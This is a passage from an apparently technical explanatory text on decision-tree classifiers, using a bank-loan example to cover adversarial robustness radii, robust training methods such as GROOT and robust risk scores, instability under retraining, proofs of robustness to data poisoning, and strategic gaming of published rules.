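If the neighbourhood and the allowed changes both use the largest-change distance, a single tree doesn't need a separate analysis. Suppose the bank wants decisions to stay the same under changes of 0.01 for everyone within 0.02 of a test applicant. This is equivalent to that applicant's own radius being at least 0.03, which can already be checked with the exact formula. The separate analysis is more useful when the two distances differ, for instance because some features are harder for an attacker to change than others.

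Samples of ten cases vary a lot by chance, so the difference between 0.7 and 0.4 is larger than one would expect in a typical audit with hundreds of cases. But Calzavara and colleagues report that the choice of test sample also had a significant effect in their experiments on public data sets, and that resilience distinguished secure models from those that seemed robust only because of a lucky sample. They acknowledge that resilience still depends on the sample, though less strongly. If the bank tests its tree only on salaried applicants, it will learn little from either measure about the self-employed.

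### Why no tree can be robust everywhere

If a tree's features vary continuously and it approves some people and refuses others, an auditor cannot certify that its decisions are robust for every possible applicant.

The approved applicant has an income of 45, a debt ratio of 30 and two years in the job. With an income of 30 and everything else unchanged, the bank refuses. If the auditor lowers the income from 45 to 30 in steps of 0.1, the decision has to change during one of the 150 steps, and the inputs before and after that step are only 0.001 apart. With steps a tenth as large, they would be 0.0001 apart. So whatever radius the auditor demands, some input fails to meet it.

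Like the earlier point about boundaries, this applies to any classifier, but only if every value between the two applicants is possible. If all the features were yes-or-no and the auditor considered only possible inputs, any two different inputs would be a distance of 1 apart, and every classifier would be robust at any smaller radius.

One way around the problem is to make the classifier abstain outside its stable region, which Calzavara and colleagues show how to do for any classifier. The bank could refer applicants to a loan officer whenever a change of 0.01 might flip the decision. This would cover 2.4% of the possible inputs, though perhaps a much larger share of actual applicants. No change of 0.01 could then turn an automatic approval into an automatic refusal, but it could still turn an approval into a referral. That does less harm if the officer can look at evidence that the tree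 does not use.

Without a third answer, the most an auditor can ask is that few real applicants lie close to a boundary. With a single open tree and a list of applicants, the auditor can calculate exactly how many do, and the number may be high. Access to the tree makes it possible to prove that Dan's radius is 0.002, but it doesn't change the radius.

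## Training trees to withstand small changes, and what it costs

To give Dan a larger robustness radius, the bank must train a different tree with an algorithm that accounts for how far cases are from the thresholds.

### Robust splitting

Chen and colleagues, who measured the radii of ordinary trees, also proposed a way to enlarge them. Their algorithm still chooses one test at a time, but it scores each test by the worst result that an opponent who has seen the test could produce by changing each training case by up to r.

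A small example has ten points and two possible tests. The first test classifies eight points correctly, but all ten are so close to its threshold that an opponent can move any of them across it, reducing the accuracy from 80% to 0%. The second test uses the other feature and classifies only seven points correctly, but the opponent can't change those seven results. A robust algorithm therefore picks the second test, although an ordinary one would pick the first for its higher accuracy on the unchanged points.

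In symbols, let D be the training cases that reach a node, and S(j, η, D) the ordinary score of a test that compares feature j with threshold η. The robust algorithm chooses j and η to maximise

min S(j, η, D′) over all D′,

where D′ is any version of D in which each case has moved by at most r under the largest-change distance. Since the test looks at only one feature, the opponent can affect the score only through cases whose value of that feature is within r of η.

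In the earlier learning example with 100 past loans, "income at least 40" reduced the Gini index by 0.18, and a test on debt ratio reduced it by 0.17. Suppose r is 0.02, so that incomes can move by 2 thousand. Suppose also that ten good loans went to people earning between 40 and 42, and ten bad ones to people earning between 38 and 40. The opponent makes these two groups swap sides:

| | Income at least 40 | Income below 40 | Reduction in Gini index |
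|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 45 good, 5 bad | 15 good, 35 bad | 0.18 |
| After the swap | 35 good, 15 bad | 25 good, 25 bad | 0.02 |

If no past borrower is within 2 points of the debt threshold, the debt test keeps its full 0.17 and goes at the root instead.

Finding the opponent's best move can take a long time. Each of the 20 loans near the income threshold can end up on either side, which gives about a million arrangements, and the algorithm has to repeat the search for every threshold on every feature. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general. The Gini index allows a shortcut because it depends only on how many good and bad loans are on each side, which leaves 11 × 11 = 121 possibilities here. But in a boosted ensemble each case has its own numbers, so counting good and bad loans is not enough.

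Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the worst case. For single trees, their opponent tries to put equal fractions of the good and bad loans above the threshold, which would make the test uninformative. For boosted trees, the algorithm checks only four cases: no loans cross the threshold, all the loans near it end up above it, all of them end up below it, or those on each side swap. In the bank's example, these would leave reductions of 0.18, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.02, and the last is the true worst case.

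### What robust splitting achieved

Chen and colleagues trained robust trees on the same three small data sets as their ordinary trees, with the same depths, and computed the exact radii of the cases that each tree classified correctly:

| | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| r used in training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average radius, ordinary tree | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.096 |
| Average radius, robust tree | 0.463 | 0.203 | 0.358 |
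| Accuracy, ordinary tree | 94.2% | 74.7% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy, robust tree | 94.8% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Test cases | 137 | 154 | 70 |

The radii roughly tripled. On the bank's income scale, the radius for diabetes would grow from 6 thousand to 20 thousand. The robust trees were no deeper than the ordinary ones, so they should be about as easy to read.

The effect on accuracy is less clear because the test sets are small. The robust tree classified one more case correctly than the ordinary tree on breast cancer, four more on ionosphere and nine fewer on diabetes. Chen and colleagues suggest that robust training can improve accuracy because it favours thresholds with few cases nearby, which also protects the tree from random noise in the training data.

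About 65% of the cases in the diabetes data set belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class is right about 65% of the time. The ordinary tree beat this by about ten points and the robust tree by only four. A tree that gives the majority answer almost everywhere has few boundaries, and the cases it gets right tend to be far from them. The robust tree may therefore have a larger radius partly because it makes fewer distinctions between patients.

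### Describing the attacker

Chen and colleagues assume that every feature can change by the same amount in either direction, and that both good and bad cases can change. Neither assumption suits loan applicants who are trying to get approved. A borrower can easily lower a debt ratio by getting a higher credit limit but cannot add five years to a job, and someone who would repay has no reason to try to get refused.

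*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduces GROOT, an algorithm that lets the user describe the attacker. For each feature, the user sets how far an attacker can lower or raise the value, from not at all to without limit. The user also sets whether attackers come from one class or both, and what share of cases involve an attack, since most people may never attempt one.

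These choices affect which test looks best. If only bad borrowers can move in the example above, the ten with incomes just below 40 cross the threshold but the ten good ones do not. The income test's reduction is then 0.07 instead of 0.02. A bank worried about typing errors should let both classes move, because errors affect good borrowers too.

GROOT is fast because it calculates the attacker's best move with a formula instead of searching for it. The attacker wants the same mix of good and bad loans on both sides of the threshold. If only bad loans can move, 25 of them would have to cross upwards to make both groups 60% good. Only ten are close enough, so the worst case is that all ten cross. This calculation takes the same time however many loans are near the threshold. GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT, an earlier method that also lets the user describe the attacker.

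Vos and Verwer compared trees with at most four tests per path on 14 data sets, using attacks that changed inputs by up to 0.1. Under attack, ordinary trees averaged 56% accuracy, Chen and colleagues' method 75%, and GROOT and TREANT 77% each. The gains varied widely by data set. GROOT raised accuracy under attack from 34% to 87% on spam emails, but ordinary trees matched it on two data sets.

Some of this variation may come from differences in units. Vos and Verwer do not mention scaling the features, and their ordinary diabetes trees kept 72% accuracy under changes of 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the average radius of 0.060 in the table above, measured on scaled features. If their features were in the original units, a change of 0.1 would barely affect an age in years but would cover half the range of a feature that runs from 0 to 0.2.

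The averages also obscure a failure on sonar data, where GROOT's trees kept 43% accuracy under attack, up from 5% for ordinary trees. A model that always predicts the more common of the two classes would do better, because it keeps at least 50% accuracy under any attack.

### Optimal robust trees

Choosing one test at a time can overestimate how vulnerable a person is to small changes, because the algorithm chooses the root before the rest of the tree is built. Finn earns 41, so a robust splitting score counts him as vulnerable to the test "income at least 40". In the finished loan tree, though, he would still get the loan if his income fell just below 40.

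Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, avoid this by training the whole tree at once. Robust training usually means finding the worst attack on each candidate model, then choosing the model whose worst attack does the least damage. Vos and Verwer prove that for a decision tree, this reduces to counting errors, where a training case is an error if any leaf it can reach within r gives the wrong decision. The best tree is the one with the fewest errors.

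When r is 0.02, Dan can reach the leaves for rules 1 and 3. Rule 3 leads to refusal, so if he is a good borrower, he counts as an error. Finn can reach the leaves for rules 1 and 4, which both lead to approval, so if he is a good borrower, he doesn't count as an error.

A general-purpose optimisation program can then search for the tree with the lowest count. Vos and Verwer proved that they had found the best possible tree for six data sets, but only for trees with at most two tests per path, which are shallower than the loan tree. They also found that the greedy methods came close to the optimum, so a bank that uses GROOT for small trees will probably get a result close to the best possible. There is no such evidence for larger trees.

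They also show how to calculate, before training, how much near-identical cases with opposite labels limit the robust accuracy of any model. The method pairs good borrowers with bad borrowers within 2r of them, forming as many pairs as possible without using anyone twice. Each pair accounts for at least one error, so if ten past loans contain two such pairs, no classifier can exceed 80% robust accuracy. If the limit is barely above the share of the larger class, the chosen r is too large for the data.

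A bank might not need to train a tree specifically for robustness. Hsu and colleagues cite related work which found that among the many small trees with nearly optimal accuracy, some are as good as trees optimised directly for properties such as robustness. They also suggest responding to attacks by switching to another near-optimal tree that doesn't share the weakness someone has found in the current one. Until the bank switches, the current tree is as fragile as before. Disclosing more of these trees also lets outsiders work out more about the bank's past borrowers.

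### Robust forests

Most recent experiments on robust training use ensembles. Gerlach and colleagues compared eight methods in 2025 and found that random forests built with GROOT or with Chen and colleagues' splitting gave the most robustness for the training time. These are their median results for GROOT, with each data set attacked at the size they had chosen for it:

| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, GROOT forest | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary | Adversarial accuracy, GROOT | Training time, ordinary | Training time, GROOT |
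|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Microsoft malware | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.6 s | 3.2 s |
| Ionosphere | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Wine | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Adult (census) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| German credit | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.04 s | 0.6 s |

On the fraud data, robust training recovered almost all the accuracy that the ordinary forest lost under attack, without reducing accuracy on unaltered data. It made no difference on the wine and census data, and did slightly worse on German credit, the data set closest to the loan example. Ordinary forests with well-chosen settings were already fairly robust on those three.

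Checking GROOT's robust forests took 10 to 100 times longer than training them, so training time is rarely the obstacle. A bank that wants to tune a model for robustness has to repeat that check for every setting it tries. TREANT, however, took up to 48 minutes to train a single forest and did not finish on the larger data sets.

Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can easily become more robust by mostly predicting the majority class, and they suspect that some of their boosted models did this on the fraud data. One sign is adversarial accuracy equal to ordinary accuracy, which a constant model always has. A robust model can have it too, so to tell the two apart, the model's accuracy must be compared with the majority class's share of the data.

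### When the data guarantee a robust tree

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask what the data must be like for a tree to be accurate, robust and readable at once. They first assume that the classes are well separated, meaning that any two cases with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature. A box of half-width r around each case then doesn't overlap the box around any case from the other class. Because a tree divides the input space into boxes, it can classify every training case correctly and give the same decision throughout that case's box.

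The difficulty is that the tree may have to be very large. Suppose every good borrower differs from every bad one by more than 0.1 in some feature. If the bank puts a threshold at every multiple of 0.1 on every feature, at least one threshold separates any such pair, so no leaf mixes the two classes. This could take 1,000 leaves with three features and 10³⁰ leaves with 30.

Separation between classes does not guarantee a readable tree, however the tree is built. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove this with a parity rule. As an illustration, suppose a bank refused anyone with an odd number of warning flags, though no real lender uses such a rule. The classes are perfectly separated because applicants with different outcomes differ on at least one flag, and yes-or-no answers are as far apart as they can be. But until a path in the tree has tested every flag, the remaining flags could make the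 total odd or even, so half the applicants who reach that point should be approved and half refused. To be right 60% of the time with 30 flags, a tree needs a size of at least 107 million.

### Risk scores

A stronger assumption gives a much better result. A *risk score* is a short list of conditions, each worth a few points, with a pass mark. The loan tree can be written as one:

| Condition | Points |
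|---|---|
| Income at least 40 | 2 |
| Debt ratio below 35 | 2 |
| Debt ratio below 20 | 1 |
| At least 5 years in the job | 1 |

The bank approves anyone with 4 points or more. This rule gives every applicant the same decision as the tree, so the radii stay the same but are easier to understand. Finn has 6 points and can lose 2 for income and still be approved, while Dan has exactly 4 and can't lose any.

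Moshkovitz and colleagues assume that the data are *linearly separable with margin γ*. Each feature is scaled to run from −1 to 1, and reversed if necessary so that higher values favour approval. The data are separable in this sense if some weighted average of the features is at least γ for every good borrower and at most −γ for every bad one. Under this assumption, they show in three steps that a short, robust risk score exists.

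**One condition is always informative.** Suppose all features are yes-or-no, coded as 1 and −1. For any borrower, the features that point to the right answer must outweigh those that point to the wrong one by at least γ. The weights add up to 1, so the features that are right have a total weight of at least (1 + γ)/2. If we pick a feature at random, with probability equal to its weight, it is right about each borrower with probability at least (1 + γ)/2. So some single feature is right about at least that fraction of the borrowers, which is better than chance. A similar argument works for numerical features with thresholds.

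**A vote among such conditions is accurate.** A boosting algorithm repeatedly picks the best condition, then gives more weight to the borrowers that condition misclassified. The algorithm needs on the order of log(1/ε)/γ² conditions to reduce the error to ε, regardless of the number of features.

**Training on shifted data makes the score robust.** Before training, the algorithm lowers every feature of each good borrower by τ and raises every feature of each bad borrower by τ. Every condition requires a feature to be at least some value, so raising a feature never lowers the score. If the score approves the shifted version of a good borrower, it must also approve everyone within τ of the original, because none of their features is lower than in the shifted version. Likewise, if it rejects the shifted version of a bad borrower, it must also reject everyone within τ of the original. When τ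 is γ/2, the shifted data are still separable, with a margin of at least γ/2.

Robustness is also easy to check for a score like this. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) considers ensembles in which every tree has just one test. Under the largest-change distance, an attacker can change each feature independently, so the worst total is the sum of the worst results for each feature. If each feature can change by slightly more than 0.10, Finn can lose 2 points for income, 1 for debt ratio and 1 for years in the job. That leaves him with 2 points, so the bank would refuse him.

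Real data fit the assumption only loosely. Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove about 3% of the breast cancer cases and 23% of the diabetes cases to make the classes linearly separable, which left margins of 0.0003 and 0.0008, respectively. For diabetes, the theorem would guarantee a radius of only 0.0004 and allow millions of conditions, so it does not explain any success short scores have in practice.

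### The comparison on 13 data sets

Moshkovitz and colleagues tested their method against ordinary trees, Chen and colleagues' robust trees, and LCPA, an earlier method for learning risk scores that ignores robustness. Seven of the 13 data sets have at least one numerical feature. In the last three columns, each cell gives the number of tests or conditions, the accuracy and the average radius:

| Data set | Majority share | Ordinary tree | Robust tree | Robust risk score |
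|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 65% | 15.2 / 94% / 0.23 | 7.4 / 94% / 0.29 | 11.0 / 96% / 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 65% | 31.2 / 74% / 0.08 | 27.9 / 73% / 0.08 | 2.1 / 65% / 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 56% | 20.3 / 76% / 0.23 | 13.6 / 79% / 0.31 | 9.5 / 82% / 0.32 |
| Ionosphere | 64% | 11.3 / 89% / 0.15 | 8.6 / 92% / 0.25 | 6.8 / 86% / 0.28 |
| Spam emails | 61% | 153.9 / 92% / 0.00 | 72.3 / 87% / 0.04 | 5.6 / 79% / 0.05 |
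| Bank marketing | 89% | 30.0 / 91% / 0.12 | 30.7 / 90% / 0.18 | 4.5 / 90% / 0.50 |
| Mammography | 54% | 27.4 / 79% / 0.47 | 12.4 / 79% / 0.50 | 1.9 / 77% / 0.50 |

Across all 13 datasets, the robust risk score was the shortest model on nine. Its accuracy was within three percentage points of the best on nine. It had the largest average radius on eleven, but that count overstates its advantage because six of those are ties at 0.50. Five of the ties are on data with only yes-or-no features, where the radius means little.

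On diabetes, the robust score's accuracy of 65% is the same as always giving the more common answer. On bank marketing, where the task is to predict which customers will open an account after a call, the robust score has a large radius and 90% accuracy, but predicting that nobody will open an account gives 89%. The ordinary tree is only slightly better there, at 91%.

The method works best on heart disease, where the robust score is shorter, more accurate and more robust than the ordinary tree. On spam, the robust score is far shorter but 13 points less accurate, and its radius is still only 0.05.

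### Do readability and robustness go together?

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that robustness and interpretability go together. When they increased the amount τ by which they worsened the spam data from 0 to 0.25, the average number of conditions in the score fell from 22.5 to 2.3, and the score's robustness radius grew from 0.006 to 0.33. Their comparison also supports this conclusion in a way they do not discuss, since Chen and colleagues' robust trees had fewer tests than ordinary trees on 11 of the 13 data sets. This makes sense because every test adds a threshold that a case might cross.

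But a short model isn't automatically robust. LCPA's scores were shorter than the ordinary trees on heart disease, bank marketing and mammography, yet their average radii were smaller. On heart disease, for example, the average radius was 0.14, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary tree. Hsu and colleagues' attacks on small trees also suggest that small models aren't necessarily robust.

Robustness can also require a more complicated model. Chen and colleagues had to use deeper trees in their robust boosted ensembles on some data sets to keep accuracy close to that of ordinary ensembles. On one set of genetic data they used five levels instead of four, and accuracy still fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. Andriushchenko and Hein used boosted trees to recognise handwritten digits and reached a robust error of 12.5% under changes of up to 0.3. This is competitive with neural networks trained for provable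 robustness, but a person can't read such an ensemble as a set of rules.

The most likely explanation for the mixed evidence is that short models and robust models both ignore fine detail in the data. Ignoring detail that is only noise does not reduce accuracy and may even improve it, as on heart disease, but ignoring detail that matters makes the model less accurate, as seems to happen with spam. As the data was made worse, Moshkovitz and colleagues' scores generally became shorter, more robust and less accurate. In the extreme case, the model has a single leaf, so anyone can read it and no attack can change its prediction, but it is right for about 65% of diabetes cases.

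The evidence for loans is thin. On the FICO credit data, robust trees and robust scores matched or slightly beat the ordinary tree's 71% accuracy, but all the features were yes-or-no, so the radii are uninformative. On the German credit data, GROOT made no improvement. A bank would have to run the comparison on its own records, with r set to the size of the errors it expects, and check that the robust tree beats both the ordinary tree and the majority share in robust accuracy.

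Even successful robust training would not protect every applicant, because it moves thresholds away from past borrowers' values, or towards values that few of them have. A later applicant whose income is just above the new threshold can be as close to a refusal as Dan was.

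## How retraining can change the rules

A bank retrains its tree as borrowers repay or default and new records come in. Even if it uses the same algorithm and mostly the same records, the new rules can be quite different from the old ones.

Retraining on slightly different data can change a tree's rules because a greedy algorithm puts the best-scoring test at the root, however narrow the margin. If a few changed records make a different test score best, the new root divides the data into different groups, and everything below it can change too.

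### One record out of ten

Suppose a bank has ten past loans and scores each test by its number of errors. Test P predicts that a loan will be repaid if the income is at least 40, and test Q predicts that it will be repaid if the debt ratio is below 35. The bank then discovers that it entered record 3 as repaid when the borrower had defaulted, and corrects the label.

| | P is wrong on | Q is wrong on | Root |
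|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | records 1 and 2 | records 3, 4 and 5 | P |
| After the correction | records 1, 2 and 3 | records 4 and 5 | Q |

P made one fewer error than Q before the correction and now makes one more, because the correction turns one of P's successes into an error and one of Q's errors into a success. If the bank had deleted record 3 instead, the tests would have tied at two errors each.

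Exactly one of the two tests, P and Q, is right on each of records 1 to 5, so they classify those borrowers in opposite ways. Correcting a single label would reverse the decision for half of the ten borrowers if the tree stopped after one test. In a tree that kept growing, the next tests would have different mistakes to correct.

### How often this happens

Bertsimas and Digalakis recount that in 1996 Breiman called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause a large change in the model it selects. This commonly happens when many different models predict about equally well. Averaging many trees makes predictions steadier, which was a main motivation for random forests. But Breiman wrote that averaging was "not a panacea" and asked whether a more stable single-tree version of CART was possible.

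Slides by Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, show a greedy algorithm producing a completely different tree after the removal of one data point. This one example does not show how often that happens. For boosted trees, *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) reports that adding or deleting one data point leaves the best test unchanged in most cases.

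In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) measured how often a tree's predictions for new cases changed when they retrained it on altered data. The tree, first trained on 6,115 records of deaths, assigns one of five causes based on interviews with relatives. Leaving out one record changed 0.2% of predictions on average. Retraining on bootstrap samples, which draw the same number of records at random with repeats allowed, changed 31.7%.

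A bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the original records, so it changes the data much more than a typical update does. A bank that adds a year of loans to ten years of records would probably see an effect between these two figures.

Averaging 500 trees, each trained on a random half of the data, reduced the bootstrap figure to 12.5%. But it raised the figure for one missing record from 0.2% to 1.3%, because choosing the halves at random adds noise, and it would leave the bank with 500 trees to read instead of one.

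### Measuring how far the rules move

Bertsimas and Digalakis compare trees through their leaf boxes. For numerical features, the distance between paths p and q is

d(p, q) = Σ (|upper limit in p − upper limit in q| + |lower limit in p − lower limit in q|) / (2 × range of the feature),

plus a penalty if the paths lead to different decisions. The method pairs the paths of the two trees in whichever way makes the total smallest. If one tree has more paths, each leftover path adds a weight that depends on how much of the features' ranges it covers. The result is then expressed as a percentage of an upper limit for trees of that depth.

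If retraining moved the loan tree's income threshold from 40 to 42, each of its five boxes would contribute 0.01 to the distance, for a total of 0.05 before conversion to a percentage. The earlier tree that tests debt first and makes the same decisions as the original is 0.525 away. The retrained tree therefore counts as about ten times closer to the original, even though it changes some applicants' decisions and the debt-first tree changes none. The distance measures changes in the rules, so changes in decisions have to be checked separately.

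Bertsimas and Digalakis ran experiments on six medical data sets with between 569 and 35,954 patients. In one example, they trained a tree on half of the data for sarcoma, a type of cancer, then retrained it on the full data set. With standard tuning, the tree shrank from four levels of tests to two and from five features to two. The distance between the two trees was 11.21% of the maximum.

The method trains many trees on the first part of the data and many more on the full data. It then looks for trees in the second group that are accurate and, on average, close to those in the first. In the sarcoma example, the chosen tree kept the same features after retraining and moved one threshold by about 7% of its range, which amounts to a distance of 0.18% on the method's measure of how far apart trees are.

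Across the six data sets, choosing the most stable of the best candidates instead of the most accurate reduced the average distance by 38%. It also reduced the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, from 0.80 to 0.76. Guessing scores 0.5, so the stable trees lose about an eighth of the most accurate trees' advantage over guessing, though Bertsimas and Digalakis describe the drop as a 4.6% loss. Compared with standard tuning, the most stable trees had a higher average AUC on three of the six data sets. They also had 22% fewer nodes on average than the most accurate candidates.

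### Learning steadier trees

Hara and Yoshida designed a tree-learning algorithm with low average sensitivity, which means the learned tree changes little, on average, when one training record is removed. The tree's accuracy is close to that of the optimal tree, and users can choose how much accuracy to trade for this stability.

Choosing tests partly at random can make a narrow margin matter less. *Classification Trees with Valid Inference via the Exponential Mechanism* (2025) does this for a different purpose, drawing each test with a probability that depends on its information gain. In the ten-record example, suppose each extra error makes a test 40% less likely to be chosen. P would then become the root with a probability of 62.5% before the correction and 37.5% after it. If the bank reused the same random number after the correction, the root would change only 25% of the time. But with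 a new random number for each run, two runs on identical data would produce different roots 47% of the time.

In *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, Suzuki (2026) instead penalises differences from the old tree. The modified algorithm scores each test by how much it reduces errors and how well it preserves the old explanations for cases the old tree got right. Suzuki trained trees on 500 records and updated them with 500 more, repeating this 100 times on each of ten data sets. With a small penalty, the updated trees improved about as much as ordinary retrained trees, and their explanations changed less. With larger penalties, the trees kept more of the old explanations but improved less. Suzuki leaves open how much this helps people who use the trees.

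Waiting for stronger evidence before choosing a test can also help when a tree learns from a continuous stream of data. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) found that a standard method added many more tests than the paper's more cautious methods. This made the standard trees larger and less stable, even though the source of the data never changed. The extra tests did make them perform slightly better after training on a very large amount of data.

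Some of the instability also comes from retuning the algorithm at every update. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) found in tests on car insurance data that strategies such as keeping the settings fixed could make boosted models considerably more stable with little effect on performance.

### Proving that false records would not matter

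Record 3 changed because of an honest correction, but someone could also add false records on purpose, an attack called data poisoning. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) shows how to prove that such an attack could not have affected a particular decision.

Write L(T) for the tree that algorithm L learns from training data T. A case x is robust to n false records if

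L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ made by removing up to n records from T.

The removed records stand for those an attacker might have added. With 1,000 records and up to ten false ones, there are about 10²³ versions of the data, far too many to train a tree on each. The proof covers them all together:

1. For each possible test, calculate the range of scores it could get with up to n records missing.
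2. Keep every test that might have the best score.
3. Follow the case down the branch it would take under each of those tests, keeping track of which records could be there, and repeat.
4. Calculate the range of possible shares for each class at the end. If the lowest share for one class is above the highest share for every other class, the decision is proved robust.

Suppose that one record in the ten-record example, before the correction, may be false. P then makes one or two errors and Q makes two or three, so either could be the root. An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 30 passes both tests, so a proof may succeed. With a debt ratio of 50, the applicant would pass only P, so no proof is possible.

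Drews and colleagues tested the method on trees that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, trained on 13,007 images. For trees with at most two tests per path, they proved that 38 of 100 test digits would keep their classification even if 64 of the training images, about 0.5%, were false. For one digit, they proved this for 192 false images, or 1.5%.

The other 62 digits may also have been robust, because the method uses approximations and can run out of time or memory, so it sometimes fails to prove that a robust decision is robust. It also doesn't cover changed labels, so a proof for one false record would not cover the correction to record 3.

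### When the decision holds but the reasons change

These proofs allow the rules to change as long as the decision stays the same. That can be enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether retraining could lose her the loan. But the bank's explanation still changes if it approves her for her income one year and for her low debts the next.

Retraining can easily change a tree's rules while leaving its predictions much the same. On FICO credit data, Edelhertz and colleagues collected 5,497 near-optimal trees that produced only 347 different sets of predictions for the 2,615 test cases. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compared ordinary trees with trees built to represent a whole random forest. When the training data changed, the ordinary trees varied much more in which features they tested, but their predictions were about as stable as those of the other trees. In Suzuki's experiments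 on thyroid data, ordinary retraining preserved most of the correct predictions, but a modified algorithm could still reduce the changes in the explanations.

A tree remains transparent when its reasons change, because each year's rules still produce that year's decisions. But the changes make it risky to read the rules as facts about borrowers. If correcting one label can replace income with debt at the root, the root is weak evidence that income matters more than debt for repayment. Hara and Yoshida also ask whether knowledge extracted from an unstable tree is reliable or just an artefact of noise. Edelhertz and colleagues cite a stricter view, that people should not interpret the parts of a model that are unstable under appropriate changes.

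The parts of a tree that stay the same after retraining can still be interpreted. When Bertsimas and Digalakis trained many trees on data about spleen injuries, every tree tested the patient's level of consciousness at the root. On breast cancer data, the most common root feature was at the root of only 39% of trees, and the next most common was at the root of 22%. A doctor has much better reason to take the root of a spleen injury tree seriously than the root of a breast cancer tree, although both are equally easy to read.

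### Stable learning and robust decisions

A tree can be stable under retraining but fragile when inputs change. Suppose the bank has so many records that retraining produces the same loan tree every year. Dan, whose income is just above the threshold, still has a robustness radius of only 0.002.

Suppose every past borrower who repaid had an income of 80 and a debt ratio of 10, and every borrower who defaulted had an income of 20 and a debt ratio of 60. "Income at least 50" and "debt ratio below 35" both separate the two groups perfectly, so retraining could replace one test with the other, even though every borrower is at least 25 points from the threshold under either test.

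The bank now adds another borrower, Gina, who has an income of 80 and a debt ratio of 60. If she repaid, the income test makes no errors and the debt test makes one, so income becomes the root. If she defaulted, debt becomes the root. The first tree would approve a later applicant with the same income and debt ratio, with a radius of 0.30, and the second would refuse them, with a radius of 0.25. Each decision is robust to fairly large changes in the application, but which one the applicant receives depends on whether Gina repaid.

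An auditor who has the published tree can calculate either radius. To find out that the rule depended on Gina, the auditor would also need the training data and the learning algorithm, because the tree does not record how close another test came to being chosen.

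## Whether publishing the rules makes them easier to game

Anyone who reads the loan tree's rules can see what would turn a refusal into an approval. Hana earns 45 thousand a year, has been in her job for two years and owes 4,000 on credit limits of 10,000. Her debt ratio is 40, so rule 2 refuses her, and the published threshold of 35 shows how far the ratio has to fall.

If the rules are published, borrowers may change the number a rule uses without becoming safer to lend to. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Students whose parents own many books tend to do well, so a school might use the number of books at home to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming and link it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being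 a good one when it becomes a target.

### Advice and attacks come from the same search

If the bank wanted to advise Hana, it would look for the nearest input it approves. The box for rule 1 is 0.05 away, because only her debt ratio has to change, and the box for rule 4 is 0.20 away. So the bank would tell her, "You would be approved if your debt ratio were below 35." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

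Someone trying to trick the tree into approving Hana would do the same calculation, which also gives her robustness radius of 0.05. So if the bank trains a new tree that gives refused applicants larger radii, its advice also becomes harder to act on.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent. They argue that only counterfactuals seem to explain a decision because of what the changed features mean, which is hard to say for the inner layers of a neural network. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and prove limits on how much their results can differ.

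Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two still differ in two ways. The first is how strictly the changed input must stay close to the original. Hana might prefer a large change she can make this month to a small one that takes three years. The second is the relationship to the true label, which for a loan is whether the applicant would repay. An adversarial example must make the model's prediction wrong, but good advice can lead to a correct approval.

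Hana could follow the bank's advice in at least three ways:

| What Hana does | Card debt | Credit limits | Debt ratio | Everything she owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends less and pays off 800 | 3,200 | 10,000 | 32 | 3,200 |
| Gets her credit limits raised | 4,000 | 12,500 | 32 | 4,000 |
| Borrows 800 from her brother to pay off the cards | 3,200 | 10,000 | 32 | 4,000 |

Only the first reduces her debt, since the other two change only the measurement. The tree receives the same three values each time, so the tree's rules and radii cannot be used to tell the three cases apart. The bank would need other information, such as when her credit limits last changed.

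Publishing a rule can even be useful if the feature it tests affects the outcome. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that an exam may lead students to study. If owing less makes people more likely to repay, a published debt limit could make some applicants safer borrowers. But a tree's rules don't show which features cause the outcome.

### Strategic classification

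Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant", who here are the bank and an applicant. The bank moves first and publishes its classifier f. The applicant sees f and can then change her values from x to Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)) that both sides know. Write 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and h(x) for the decision she deserves on her original values. The payoffs are:

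- for the bank, the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x);
- for the applicant, f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

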